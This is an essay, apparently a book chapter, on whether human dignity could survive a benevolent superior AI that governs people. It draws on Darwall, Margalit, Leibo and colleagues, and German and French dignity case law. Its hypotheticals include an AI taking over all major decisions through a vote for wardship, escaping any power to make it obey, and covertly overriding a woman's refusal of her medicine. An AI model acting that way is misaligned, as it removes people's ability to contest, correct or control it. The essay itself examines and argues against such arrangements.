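Recognition respect is owed to persons regardless of their ability, but somebody has to judge who is a person. If persons are beings who pass some threshold of capacity, as in Waldron's account of range properties, that judgment is itself an appraisal. The grandmaster lets her opponent choose his own moves because he knows how to play. If he were a toddler who had put a chess piece in his mouth, she would take it away from him. A superior mind might be so far above both the man and the toddler in ability that it saw no important difference between them.

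Darwall has an answer, because the capacity that matters to him is the capacity to make demands and answer them. The beekeeper has this capacity however clever the mind is, though the toddler doesn't have it yet. The mind may also commit itself to recognizing this capacity in her by how it treats her. If it fines her for damaging an embankment and expects her to accept that she deserved the fine, it is treating her as someone who can answer for what she does. It can't then dismiss her complaints on the grounds that she isn't. As Stern explains in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, Darwall holds that even God couldn't have sole authority to impose obligations, because all rational individuals must share that authority.

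But the mind could stay consistent by making no demands. It could put the embankment out of everyone's reach and fine nobody, as a farmer puts up a fence without blaming the sheep. It would have power over people without claiming authority over them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint* raises a related doubt by noting that duelling also seemed to involve demands between people, yet someone can now think "Ungentlemanly, so what?" without error. A superior mind might similarly recognise that it had been disrespectful and not care. Darwall's argument shows what the mind would have to accept if it dealt with people as responsible beings, but it doesn't show that the mind must deal with them that way.

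Lingle ties recognition to esteem more closely than Darwall does. She asks why both attitudes should count as respect, and argues that recognition derives from a more basic attitude of valuing someone's perspective and trying to see things as that person does. A teacher does something like this when she sees why a pupil's wrong answer made sense to him. For Lingle, treating people with respect means acting as one would if one valued each person's perspective on how to live together.

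Lingle limits the perspective that matters to a particular subject, so a superior mind could still have reason to respect people even if it had little reason to value their perspective on most things. The beekeeper's theory of floods may be worthless, but that doesn't discredit her view of what she would lose in the clearance, or of whether she could reasonably object to it. The mind could probably predict this view word for word. But Lingle distinguishes knowing how things seem to someone from trying to see them that way oneself, and a perfect prediction would give the mind only the knowledge.

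### When one side is nearly always right

Even if a superior mind recognised people as persons, it might come to acknowledge their decisions only out of courtesy, without letting them affect what it did. A driver may similarly thank her father for each short cut he suggests and still follow the satellite navigation. If people were often wrong, a mind that let their decisions count would have to accept worse results, and it might be tempted to let them count only when the outcome didn't matter.

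If people had a right to run their own lives only because they were good at it, it would be hard to resist letting a superior mind run them instead. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that individuals may be the best judges of what will bring them pleasure. A superior mind might be a better judge, in which case this argument would favour letting it decide. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that someone can have authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons you already have. By that standard, a superior mind would have authority over nearly everything people do.

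In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall replies to Raz that the benefit of following someone's instructions is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority. A financial expert may know so much that her client would do best to follow all her instructions, but she still has no right to his obedience. If he spends his savings on a boat against her advice, he is unwise but does not wrong her.

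Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, makes the same point about families. Parents may give little or no weight in itself to a small child's protest against healthy food, but they fail to respect their middle-aged daughter if they press her to eat her broccoli when she comes home. Darwall supposes that they have thought carefully about her welfare, including the value to her of making her own choices, and concluded that nagging her would still do her good. He thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but he would object even if they were right, because they are ignoring her authority to demand, within certain limits, that they leave such choices to her.

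If Darwall is right, people's authority over their own lives never depended on being the best judges of them, so they would not lose it when a better judge arrived. Ordinary practice supports him. Adults with terrible judgement may choose their own jobs and spouses, and they keep that right when they meet someone wiser. The daughter gained the same authority by growing up, even though her parents may still be far more sensible than she is.

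The child's protest carries little weight because she can't yet take responsibility for her choices. An adult can, so her protest still carries weight, even though a superior mind might reply that all human beings are small children compared with it. People also care about much besides their own welfare. Darwall gives the example of environmentalists who work for results that may come only long after they are dead. Knowing exactly what would benefit people would therefore not be enough for a superior mind to know what they should do with their lives.

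The reply applies less fully when a decision affects everyone. If the bad chess player and the grandmaster were partners against a third player, for a prize that both needed, the bad player could not claim every second move just because he was a person. Darwall mentions the idea that people have a claim to a kind of "vote" in matters that concern them, and the flood channel concerns the beekeeper. But she would have one vote among many, not a veto, and the people downstream might reasonably prefer to follow the mind. If they did, her vote would still be more than a courtesy as long as enough votes like hers could have stopped the diggers.

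### A status that a community enacts

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers because doing so is useful, and they don't ask what persons really are. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has done, because its owners may be far away or hard to identify. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person without claiming that it was conscious. Leibo and colleagues want to give some AI systems their own bundles, for instance so that courts can penalise a system that outlives its owner.

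On this view, dignity is a particularly weighty form of recognition respect, which others owe to someone because the community has given her the status of a person. Leibo and colleagues call it a "debate stopper". People have learned from painful experience that once they describe a group as a mere means to some project, they can easily justify making its members suffer. Anyone who appeals to the group's dignity refuses to hear that justification.

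This avoids the difficulty about capacities, because the community doesn't have to find that people have enough of any ability. The beekeeper would be a person because others treated her as one, however far a superior mind exceeded her abilities. Her status would also be fairly stable, since one member can hardly change the community's norms alone.

The status would be less stable if the superior mind helped decide who held it. Leibo and colleagues note that norms can shift with the balance of power between groups. If the mind ran the courts, the schools and the post, its conduct would be a large part of how the community treated people. Suppose it gradually stopped treating people as persons, and people got used to this and stopped treating one another as persons too. Darwall could say that they still had the authority to demand an explanation. Leibo and colleagues could say that the old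 arrangement had been more useful, but the mind might ask who it had been useful to, and they could not reply that the mind was mistaken about what people are.

The mind might instead let people keep their status but change the rights and duties that came with it. Leibo and colleagues suggest several such bundles for AI, including "sanctionability without suffrage", under which a system could face penalties but not vote. A superior mind could offer people the same terms. The beekeeper would lose her vote, but she would still own her hives, pay taxes and fines, and legally remain a person.

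Leibo and colleagues see some of this danger. They warn that humans' bundle of rights is not fixed either, and describe someone who lets an AI assistant handle first her diary, then her emails and finally her goals, until she merely approves its plans. They also note that machines already accept or reject people's claims about who they are. A banking app, for example, may refuse a customer who seems to have made payments in two distant countries in quick succession. They fear a future in which a biometric scan matters more than being a good friend or a community leader, and in which poor people sell their credentials to wealthy AIs. A superior mind could then deprive someone of her standing without any decision about dignity. For example, a face scanner might fail to recognize the beekeeper because her face is swollen from stings, and keep her out of her own hearing.

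As a precaution, people could let a superior mind help decide everything except who counts as a person. They could argue that nobody with so much power over the result should judge such a case. But if the mind's own personhood was in question, it could object that people were deciding its status without hearing from it.

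## The object formula and the limits of consent in European law

The researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that people are persons because their community treats them as persons. If so, the community could presumably vote to stop treating them that way. The Germans who drafted a new constitution in 1948 and 1949 wanted to rule this out, because a German state had just denied that status to millions of people. Article 1 of the *Basic Law* begins, "Human dignity shall be inviolable", and requires all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 79 forbids parliament to amend this principle, however large the majority.

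An early draft of Article 1, quoted by the legal philosopher Werner Maihofer, began by stating that the state exists for the sake of people, not people for the sake of the state. A benevolent superior mind could accept that. But the drafters left the statement out, and German courts have had to work out for themselves what dignity requires of a government.

### Dürig's formula

Germany's Basic Law doesn't define dignity. The best-known test comes from the jurist Günter Dürig, who wrote in *Der Grundrechtssatz von der Menschenwürde* (1956) that the state violates dignity when it degrades an actual human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Lawyers call this the object formula. It draws on Kant's ban on using people merely as means, and the word "replaceable" recalls Kant's contrast between dignity and price.

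The formula describes how someone can violate dignity but leaves open what dignity is, so judges can use it whether they think dignity is rank or inner worth. Dürig himself thought that people's minds raise them above impersonal nature and enable them to be conscious of themselves, determine themselves and shape their surroundings. People would still be conscious of themselves alongside a superior mind, but it would take over much of that shaping.

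German law students still learn two accounts of where dignity comes from, and Durner presents both in *Staatsrecht II*. In the first, every human being has dignity from the start. In the second, which Durner attributes to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, people have no innate dignity and create it by using their freedom. The usual objection to Luhmann is that someone who cannot act, such as a patient in a coma, would have no dignity. A superior mind could not remove innate dignity, but if Luhmann is right, it could leave people with fewer chances to create any.

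The three parts of Dürig's formula usually apply together, but they might not under a superior mind. If such a mind carries the beekeeper to safety against her will, it doesn't break Kant's ban on using people merely as means, and it may regard her as irreplaceable. She could still be an object, in the sense that it acts on her and doesn't have to answer her.

Dürig's critics think the word "object" is too loose to be useful. FAZ's *Große Würde kleine Münze* (2001) calls the formula circular, since it explains a violation of dignity as a degradation, and asks whether political and social life can avoid treating people as objects. A tax office, for example, treats millions of people as numbers and takes their money whether or not they agree.

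### Wiretaps and life sentences

The Federal Constitutional Court faced this difficulty in 1970. Two years earlier, parliament had amended the constitution so that the intelligence services could tap people's telephones without telling them. Those affected could not go to court, and bodies appointed by parliament would check the taps instead. The state of Hesse challenged the amendment. The contents of the court's wiretapping judgment (1970) list an expert opinion by Dürig himself.

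Five of the eight judges upheld the amendment. They said that the object formula could only indicate the direction in which to look for violations, since people are often mere objects of circumstances, of social change and even of the law, which they have to obey whatever their interests. To violate someone's dignity, the state must call into question, as a matter of principle, that the person is a subject at all, or show arbitrary disregard for the person's dignity. The majority added that such treatment has to express contempt for the value people have as persons. But they struck down part of the law that carried out the amendment. According to *Klass and Others v. Germany*, a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, they held that officials must tell people about a tap afterwards if doing so no longer endangers its purpose.

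The other three judges, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), thought the whole amendment void. They objected that the majority's test would reduce the guarantee of dignity to a ban on torture, the pillory and the methods of the Third Reich. The Gestapo had tortured Fabian von Schlabrendorff himself for his part in the resistance to Hitler. The dissenters held that the state must not deal with people summarily, from above. *Zum Menschenwürdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017) argues that this principle is too general for any court to apply to the facts of a case.

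A different weakness of the majority's test is that a benevolent ruler would always pass the part about contempt. Suppose the superior mind listened to every conversation in the village so that it could send help when someone had a heart attack. It would feel no contempt for anyone. The dissenters would ask whom the villagers could complain to, which seems the better question.

On 21 June 1977, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a Berlin police officer who also sold drugs. A court in Verden believed he had shot an addict who was threatening to report him. The law required a life sentence for this kind of murder, and the Verden judges doubted that such a sentence was compatible with dignity. The Constitutional Court upheld the sentence but required that every prisoner keep a real chance of release.

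At the time, prisoners serving life could get out early only through a pardon. By the end of 1975, the authorities had pardoned 702 of the 1,915 people sentenced to life since the war, and life prisoners had served about 20 years on average. The judges nevertheless held that the possibility of a pardon was not enough. Officials granted pardons at their discretion, often gave no proper reasons, and answered to no court. The judges required a statute that set out the conditions and procedure for release. Parliament passed one in 1981, and courts still test long sentences against it. In 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court decided another case about a life prisoner's realisable chance of regaining freedom.

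The judges reached this result without finding that long imprisonment damages people. One expert, who had examined more than a hundred life prisoners, said their personalities were usually unharmed. Another, who ran a prison in Hamburg, said a life sentence typically harmed every part of a person's inner life. The judges could not settle this, but held that a state touches the core of dignity if it takes away all hope of release, regardless of how the prisoner's personality develops.

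This judgment is more relevant to a superior mind than any other in the series. The pardoning authorities were fairly generous, but the court required prisoners' hope of release to rest on law. If the mind promised to return power to people once it thought them ready, they would depend on its discretion just as the prisoners had depended on the authorities'. The comparison has limits, since the beekeeper would not be in a cell. The court also allowed the state to hold a prisoner for life if he remained dangerous, and the mind could use this exception if it concluded that people would always be dangerous to themselves.

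### Hijacked planes and equal members

In January 2003 an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and alone, and he landed safely. Two years later, the German parliament responded to this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a law that allowed the defence minister to have a hijacked plane shot down if the hijackers meant to kill people with it. Six frequent flyers challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

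The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck down the law. The judges held that a state which shot down the plane would kill the passengers and crew as a means to save others, and so would treat them as mere objects. They called the suggestion that passengers accept this risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also held that dignity doesn't depend on how long someone has left to live, so the state could not justify the killing on the ground that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. They found no such violation in shooting at a plane with only the attackers on board. The attackers could turn back at any time, they reasoned, and a state that holds them responsible for their choices is treating them as subjects.

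*Menschenwürde als staatskritische Absolutheitsregel* (2006) presents the judgment as making Dürig's formula more precise. The formula would certainly stop a superior mind from flooding a village with the villagers still in it, even to save a city, but it would not clearly stop the mind from moving them out first. When a German government takes land for a dam, courts weigh the owners' interests against the public's without finding that anyone has been reduced to an object.

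The judges' remark about boarding passengers also applies if the mind claims that people would have agreed to its plans had they understood them, because nobody gave that consent either. The passengers' claim to protection did not depend on anyone's prediction, and the beekeeper has not consented just because the mind correctly predicts that she would. The mind therefore could not justify its plans by replying that the court dismissed the passengers' consent as unrealistic, whereas its own predictions of what people would agree to are nearly always right.

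In 2017 the court considered whether to ban the NPD, a far-right party that wanted an ethnically defined national community. It refused because the party was too weak to achieve its aims, but found that those aims violated human dignity. The judges said that dignity is egalitarian and depends only on belonging to the human species. Respecting someone as a person includes recognising them as an equal member of the legal community, so a legally inferior status is incompatible with human dignity.

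This is nearly Waldron's principle that there is only one sort of human person. It protects babies and people with dementia, because it doesn't depend on any ability. But the judges were comparing human beings with one another. A superior mind that governed everyone alike would put no group of people below another, so a court would have to decide whether all of humanity could have the inferior status.

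### Dignity against consent

The prisoners and the passengers wanted protection against the state. In other cases, officials have used dignity to stop people from doing what they had agreed to do.

In December 1981 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that a businessman could not have a licence for a peep show. A woman would dance naked on a revolving stage surrounded by single booths, and a customer who put a coin in the slot could watch her briefly through a flap. The court had no objection to striptease, in which a performer appears before an audience she can see. In the peep show, customers paid as if they were using a vending machine and stayed hidden while she was on view, which the court thought presented her as a thing. The women had agreed to the work, but the court held that dignity is an objective value and that nobody can validly waive respect for it. The women were not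 parties to the case, which the businessman had brought.

Ten years later Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, was earning his living in discotheques, where customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed while he wore protective clothing. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned the show in October 1991. A lower court annulled the ban, but in October 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld it. The court held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect. It found that the show violated dignity by its very purpose, because it used a disabled person as a projectile and presented him as such, even though he was safe, willing and paid.

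Wackenheim complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the ban discriminated against him. He argued that work gives people dignity and that there were few jobs in France for someone like him. In July 2002 the committee rejected the complaint. It accepted that the ban affected only people with dwarfism, but said they were the only people who could be thrown. It found the ban necessary to protect public order, including human dignity.

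In the third case, nobody was degraded in the way the dancer or Wackenheim supposedly was. Omega, a company in Bonn, ran a hall called the Laserdrome, where players shot at one another with laser guns and scored by hitting sensors on their opponents' jackets. In 1994 the city forbade Omega to run games that simulated killing. The German courts agreed that such a game violates dignity, because it encourages players to deny others the respect that every person is due. Omega claimed that the ban restricted the freedom to provide services across the European Union, since its equipment and game format came from a British company and the game was legal in Britain. In October 2004 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ban, holding that EU law also protects human dignity and that a member state may protect it more strictly than others do.

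### Who decides what is dignified

In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword call this use of the idea "dignity as constraint". They contrast it with "dignity as empowerment", which supports people's right to choose for themselves.

Critics of the constraint find it paternalistic, and Wackenheim's case shows why. The mayor and the judges replaced his view of what was dignified with their own, and he lost his livelihood. One can even turn Dürig's formula against them, because they used their authority to decide for him in the name of dignity. It is also unclear which sort of dignity he had put at risk, since being thrown could not remove his inner worth, and any harm to his bearing was arguably his own business.

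The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favor of self-determination in February 2020. Since 2015, it had been a crime in Germany to offer help with suicide as a regular service. Seriously ill people, doctors and associations that provided such help challenged the law, and the court struck it down. It held that people have a right to end their own lives and to accept help from others willing to give it. The right isn't limited to people who are ill, and the state may not judge whether someone's reasons are good.

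Supporters of the ban had argued that a person who kills herself destroys the basis of her own dignity, because only a living person can be a subject. The judges answered that a person who freely decides to die exercises, for the last time, the autonomy that belongs to dignity. They still allowed the state to check that the decision is free. The person must know the relevant facts and the alternatives, must not be acting under pressure or because of an acute mental disorder, and must have a settled wish to die.

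German law therefore lets a woman choose to die, although the court of 1981 would not let her perform in a peep show. The two decisions came from different courts almost forty years apart, and the law on sex work changed in between. By 1990 the Federal Administrative Court was refusing licences for peep shows on grounds of public morals instead of dignity, and since 2002 prostitutes have been able to sue for their pay. The claim that nobody can waive respect for her own dignity looks hard to maintain after 2020.

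A better argument for the older decisions is that one person can't waive a status held in common. A judge who enjoys insults can't allow lawyers to abuse her in court, because the protection belongs to the office. A citizen can't sell her vote, partly because the sale would make other people's votes worth less. Similarly, if customers learn from Wackenheim's show that people with dwarfism are fun to throw, a woman with dwarfism who never agreed to the show may have to deal with those customers at a bus stop.

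This argument suits dignity as rank better than dignity as inner worth, since people who share a rank can damage it for one another. It is also less paternalistic, because it protects the woman at the bus stop rather than protecting Wackenheim from himself. But it depends on a claim about what customers learn, and the French judges required no evidence for that claim. Without such a requirement, the argument could justify banning almost anything that embarrasses other members of a group.

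### Decisions by machine

German judges have begun to apply the object formula to AI. *Grundlagenpapier 2026* (2026), by a working group under the court presidents Stefanie Otte and Andreas Singer, considers how courts may use AI. Citing the 1977 judgment, it concludes that a court affects people's dignity if it degrades them to objects and no longer recognises them as responsible persons. It adds that nobody may reduce a human being to the numerical logic of a machine.

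The working group rules out fully automated trials. Software may help a judge, but the judge must lead the hearing and have sole power over the final decision. Dignity plays only a small part in this argument. The group covers it in a few lines and refers readers to its section on the right to be heard, which the constitution guarantees separately. It also relies on the rule that only judges may exercise judicial power. Stummvoll's *Der Robo-Judge und das Grundgesetz* (2025), the summary of a talk on fully automated judgments, likewise focuses mainly on whether judicial independence could survive them.

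The working group points out that the EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't list robot judges among its forbidden practices. The Act treats AI that helps judges apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble says that people must keep control of the final decision. Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation. *Aufklärung 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is about this right.

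It is harder to say when a human being is really deciding. The EU's Court of Justice faced this question in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and that the bank decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Neiling (2025), in *Automatische Entscheidungsfindungen*, states the result as a rule that refusing credit on the basis of the score is an automated decision in an individual case. By the same reasoning, a superior mind that only advised a parliament would be governing if the parliament always followed its advice.

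The working group similarly warns that judges may adopt a program's suggestions automatically, and that they would be under pressure if they had to justify every departure from them. It thinks judges can't take responsibility for a decision unless they adequately understand its basis. If judges had to understand a superior mind's reasoning before signing its judgments, they might be able to sign very few of them.

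Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person may consent to a fully automated decision, such as one about a loan, but she keeps the right to have a human review it, to state her point of view and to contest the result. The law thus respects her choice while ensuring that she can still appeal to a person. Orwat's *Algorithmische Differenzierung und Diskriminierung aus Sicht der Menschenwürde* counts violations of dignity among the risks of automated systems that sort people into groups, so some such protection is needed whether or not those people have consented.

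### A free vote for wardship

Suppose a country debates for a year whether to let a superior mind make all its major decisions, with no provision for ending the arrangement. The mind stays out of the campaign. Four fifths of the voters vote yes, and the beekeeper votes no.

In the judgment on assisted suicide, the judges protected each person's control over her own life. This seems to favour the majority, since people who may end their own lives can hardly be forbidden to hand over their affairs, and a choice isn't invalid merely because it is irreversible. But the judges gave nobody a right to make such a choice for a neighbour, so the majority's consent doesn't replace the beekeeper's. The safeguards would also be hard to satisfy, because voters would need to know what they were giving up, and few could know what it is like to live under a superior mind for fifty years.

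The decisions that set consent aside would help the beekeeper only if wardship is degrading. If it is, even a unanimous vote couldn't justify it, because Wackenheim and the dancers were willing too. But those decisions concerned people displayed as things, and a courteous government would not display anyone. The Omega case is a closer comparison. If the game was wrong because it taught players to deny others respect, a court could ask whether wardship would teach people that their own opinions don't count. Countries could reasonably give different answers, as Germany and Britain did about the game.

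The German constitution contains a more direct obstacle. Under Article 20, all state authority comes from the people, and Article 79 protects both that principle and human dignity from amendment. In its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court held that each citizen's claim to a free and equal share in public authority is rooted in human dignity. A parliament that transferred all large decisions to a superior mind would violate both articles, even if the voters had told it to.

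The voters might instead replace the constitution. Article 146 allows the German people to adopt a new one freely, and the preamble says that they made the present one by their own constituent power. In 2009 the court expressly left open whether dignity would limit even a people adopting a new constitution. A people that can't choose its form of government isn't fully self-governing, but the drafters of 1949 had seen what governments with popular support could do to a minority.

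People under wardship would not be used as means, because the mind would serve their interests, but they might still be mere objects. On the 1970 majority's view, having to obey would not be enough to make them objects. They would still own property, make contracts and perhaps sue one another, so it would be hard to say that the mind denied they were subjects. For the dissenters, the answer would depend on whether anyone could contest what the mind did. Their view fits better with the court's refusal in 1977 to let prisoners depend on the goodwill of officials who mostly treated them well. Someone who is cared for but can demand nothing is an object of care, even if she is not used as a means.

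Good care can respect a person's will. German law on adult guardianship, reformed with effect from 2023, forbids a court to appoint a guardian against an adult's free will. A guardian may act only in the areas where the person needs help and must normally follow the person's wishes. A court supervises the guardian and must review the arrangement at least every seven years. An old man who can't manage his money may therefore have a guardian for his bank account and still decide where he lives, and he can complain to the court about the guardian.

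A people could vote for wardship on similar terms. The mind would handle flood defences and epidemics, follow people's wishes where it could, and answer to a court that could overrule it. Voters would decide every seven years whether to continue. The 1977 judgment suggests that the date of that vote should be fixed by law, not by the mind, so that a child born after the first vote, who had agreed to nothing, would know when she could vote to end the arrangement. But the German guardian obeys the court because the state can make him. If nobody could make the mind obey, the child's release would depend on the mind's discretion even with a date fixed by law, as a prisoner's does when his only hope is a pardon.

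## Humiliation and institutions that care

A court can check whether a guardian has spent his ward's money honestly, but it seldom hears how he talks to her. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks that institutions can humiliate people even while giving them a fair share of goods. In *The Decent Society* (Margalit, 1996), published in German as *Politik der Würde* ("Politics of Dignity"), he calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people, and civilised if its members do not humiliate one another. He suggests that communist Czechoslovakia could count as civilised but not decent. A pensioner there might have had considerate neighbours and still dreaded visiting government offices.

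Margalit took the phrase "decent society" from the American philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who told him that the decent society was a more urgent problem than the just one. Conversations with Palestinians in the occupied territories, and with immigrants to Israel from the former Eastern bloc, later convinced him that honour and humiliation are central to people's lives.

He defines decency by what institutions avoid, partly because removing serious evils is more urgent than creating goods. He also thinks people may show respect mainly as a by-product of doing other things, much as nobody becomes spontaneous by deciding to. A superior mind that set out to display respect might produce many outward gestures of it, whereas trying not to humiliate anyone would require it to examine what its arrangements did to people.

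### A sound reason

The book's first chapter, published in Polish as *Upokorzenie* (Margalit, 2020), defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives a person sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. Self-respect is the honour people give themselves just for being human, whereas self-esteem depends on what they achieve. Having reason to feel humiliated is different from feeling humiliated. Anyone near a loose tiger has reason to be afraid, even a toddler who wants to stroke it, and normally nobody has reason to fear a housefly. Likewise, the beekeeper whose village the superior mind wants to clear could be humiliated while feeling content, or could take offence without having been humiliated.

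In *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, Lukes (1997) sets out Margalit's three forms of humiliation: treating people as if they were not human, such as beasts or machines; rejecting them from the "Family of Man"; and acting in ways that show or cause a loss of basic control over their lives. Margalit regards these as closely linked senses of one word, but Lukes doubts this, noting that surgeons properly treat people as machines during an operation. His doubt matters here because a benevolent superior mind might cause one form without the others. It would take a good deal of control away from people, but it need not treat them as animals or deny that they belong to the human family.

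Lukes also asks who decides whether a reason is sound. Margalit favours a presumption that vulnerable minorities are right about which gestures humiliate them. Lukes doubts that the vulnerable are always right, since dogmatic beliefs or passionate temperaments make some people easily hurt. His worry is fair in a country with many groups and independent courts. Under a superior mind, however, everybody would be vulnerable, and the only other judge might be the mind itself. The presumption would then be worth keeping even if people were often wrong, because without it the mind would judge complaints against itself.

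### Respect without a special trait

Margalit gives three ways to justify respect for human beings. The positive one rests on a trait that all people have and that deserves respect. He proposes radical freedom, the ability to change the course of one's life at any time, which even a murderer keeps because he can still repent.

The sceptical justification starts from doubt that any such trait exists and from the fact that people do respect one another. On this view, being human matters because of this attitude, which doesn't rest on an earlier discovery about humans. Burial is a good example. Margalit (2007) observes in *Human Dignity between Kitsch and Deification* that people are expected to treat even their enemies' bodies differently from animal carcasses. A corpse can't reason, choose or object, so this treatment can't be a way of honouring its abilities.

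The negative justification is an argument only against humiliating people, not for respecting them. Humiliation is wrong because it is a kind of cruelty, one that hurts people through what an act means to them. The argument requires only that people can be hurt in this way.

Cruelty to a being is wrong whatever its level of intelligence. Neither the sceptical nor the negative justification depends on comparing humans with anything else, so neither would fail if humans stopped being the most able beings on earth. This is a considerable advantage over Kateb's account, and even over the range property, which leaves room for a second threshold above the human one.

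Each has a weakness, though. The sceptical justification works among people who already share the attitude. Margalit compares moral respect to the respect aristocrats received for their family trees, except that everyone belongs to the same family, with equal rank. A superior mind would be outside that family. If it never adopted the custom of respecting humans, the sceptic could tell it only that humans have this custom.

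The negative justification doesn't depend on membership, because an outsider can be cruel to the family too, and a benevolent mind would want to avoid cruelty. But cruelty usually involves suffering, and on Margalit's definition people can be humiliated without feeling anything. Suppose the mind kept people so comfortable that none of them minded having no say in anything. They might have sound reason to consider their self-respect injured, yet it would be hard to call the mind cruel. Explaining what was wrong would probably require returning to the positive justification, that people have a freedom worth respecting even when they don't miss it.

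### Charity and the welfare society

Margalit thinks poverty humiliates people. Parents who can't feed or house their children lose control over what matters most to them, and both they and others may think they have failed as human beings. He also doesn't think people can always escape humiliation by refusing help. A commune without governing institutions might spare its members contact with officials but leave them poor enough to be humiliated anyway. If the beekeeper turned down everything the superior mind offered and ended up cold and hungry in a shed, she would not necessarily have saved her dignity.

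How help is given also matters. Suppose a widow can't afford to heat her house, and a rich neighbour sends her coal every winter because he pities her. She has to seem needy enough to deserve it and thank him for it, and she may lose it if they quarrel about a hedge. Margalit objects to a society that relies on such charity because people who give out of pity tend to feel superior and expect gratitude.

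Now suppose the law gives her a fuel allowance. The clerk who handles her claim is rude and loses her form twice. Margalit admits that welfare offices often humiliate people in practice, but he thinks officials could correct this fault, whereas condescension is part of pity. The widow can complain about the clerk, and she is entitled to her money even if he dislikes her. She owes him no thanks, because he is only giving her what is hers. The charming neighbour gives her more reason than the rude clerk to consider her self-respect injured.

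Lukes finds a contradiction in this part of the book. Margalit says we can ignore officials' intentions when they degrade people, yet he criticises charity for its motive. The contradiction matters when the giver is a superior mind, which might feel no pity and want no gratitude. If motive were the whole problem with charity, such a mind could give people everything as a gift without humiliating them. But part of the objection to charity applies whatever the giver's motive. Even if the widow's neighbour gave her the coal out of pure affection, she would depend on his goodwill, because she could not demand it.

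### A test for care

The superior mind might clear the village and then look after the beekeeper in a flat in town. She is seventy-four and has a weak heart. Margalit's account suggests what to ask about her care, though he did not write about such a case.

If a superior mind supplies a woman's heart medicine, the first question is whether she receives it as a right or as a favour. It is a right if a published rule entitles everyone with her condition to it, and a favour if she gets it because the mind is fond of her. She must also be able to rely on the rule when she is being difficult. If the mind answered her a little more slowly after each complaint, she would soon learn to act grateful instead of complaining.

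She must also be able to contest what the mind does. If it stops the medicine because it has found that the pills no longer help, she needs both an explanation and someone else who can look at the evidence and order the mind to start again. Without that outside review, the mind could interpret her right as it likes.

Privacy is hard to protect when caring well for a woman with a weak heart involves knowing a lot about her. The mind might tell from her footsteps that she is about to fall ill, and from her voice that she has been crying. Margalit's examples of humiliation include invasions of privacy by Stalinist officials and by the press. A benevolent mind would expose nothing to the neighbours, but being watched constantly, even by a single observer, could still leave her with no part of her life under her own control. She ought to be able to choose which rooms it may listen in, even if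 help sometimes arrives too late as a result.

People receiving care have to be able to refuse a service without being penalized. A woman may want the medicine but not the cleaner, or the cleaner on Tuesdays but not on Sundays. If turning down one service means losing the rest, she isn't really free to refuse it.

Finally, the mind should treat her as an adult. Margalit considers the argument that an institution doesn't humiliate people when it overrides their preferences to serve their real interests. He says the usual answer is that people have a right to make mistakes about what is best for them, and he calls paternalism especially humiliating because it treats people as immature. If the beekeeper refused her pills and the mind dissolved them in her honey, she might live longer, but the mind would have treated her like a fussy child.

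There may be exceptions. In *Self-Respect Paternalism*, Midtgaard discusses the influential view that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist assumes an attitude of superiority. He argues that interfering with people because they lack proper self-respect is not, all things considered, insulting. Someone who makes a bullied man stop apologising to his brother may be interfering for the man's own good, but hardly looks down on him. A superior mind could claim that it really is superior. That would be true of its knowledge of cardiology, but knowing more gives it no reason to hide the pills when it could tell her what it knows.

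Many hospitals and care homes staffed by humans would fail this test. A superior mind could do better than most of them on published rules, refusals and tone of voice, since it would never be tired or short of time. But good behavior alone would not let people contest its decisions, because that requires someone else to have the power to overrule it.

### Whether a machine can humiliate

Margalit writes that only humans can humiliate, though they need not mean to. He holds that living conditions can be humiliating only if people cause them, by what they do or fail to do. His example is Shakespeare's Richard III, who is so deformed that dogs bark at him. Richard has every reason to lament his fate, but no sound reason to feel humiliated so long as his deformity comes from nature.

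Taken literally, this implies that if the mind counts as part of nature, the beekeeper has no more reason to feel humiliated when the mind moves her out of her house than if the river had done so.

But people built the mind and put it in charge. Since Margalit thinks omissions can humiliate, those people could humiliate her through it without intending any harm. A town council that replaced its benefits office with a program nobody could appeal to would be responsible for the result, even if no councillor ever looked at a case. In the early years of the mind's rule, its makers and the government that installed it could likewise be responsible for humiliating her.

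This answer gets weaker with time. After two centuries, the makers would be dead, the mind would have rewritten itself, and no living person could change the arrangement. By Margalit's rule, people's position would then resemble Richard's. The rule would imply that their humiliation ended when escape became impossible, which is hard to believe.

Margalit's own treatment of religion suggests a better answer. He explains that people who regard old age and ugliness as humiliating may be assuming that God uses nature to raise people up or bring them low. Margalit calls this a secondary, metaphorical sense of humiliation. But he adds that he and they agree that humiliation needs someone to cause it, and disagree about whether nature is neutral. Whether treatment is humiliating therefore seems to depend on whether there is a mind behind it, and with a superior mind there is one. It knows what losing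 her home means to the beekeeper and could act differently, so in this respect it is much more like God than like the river.

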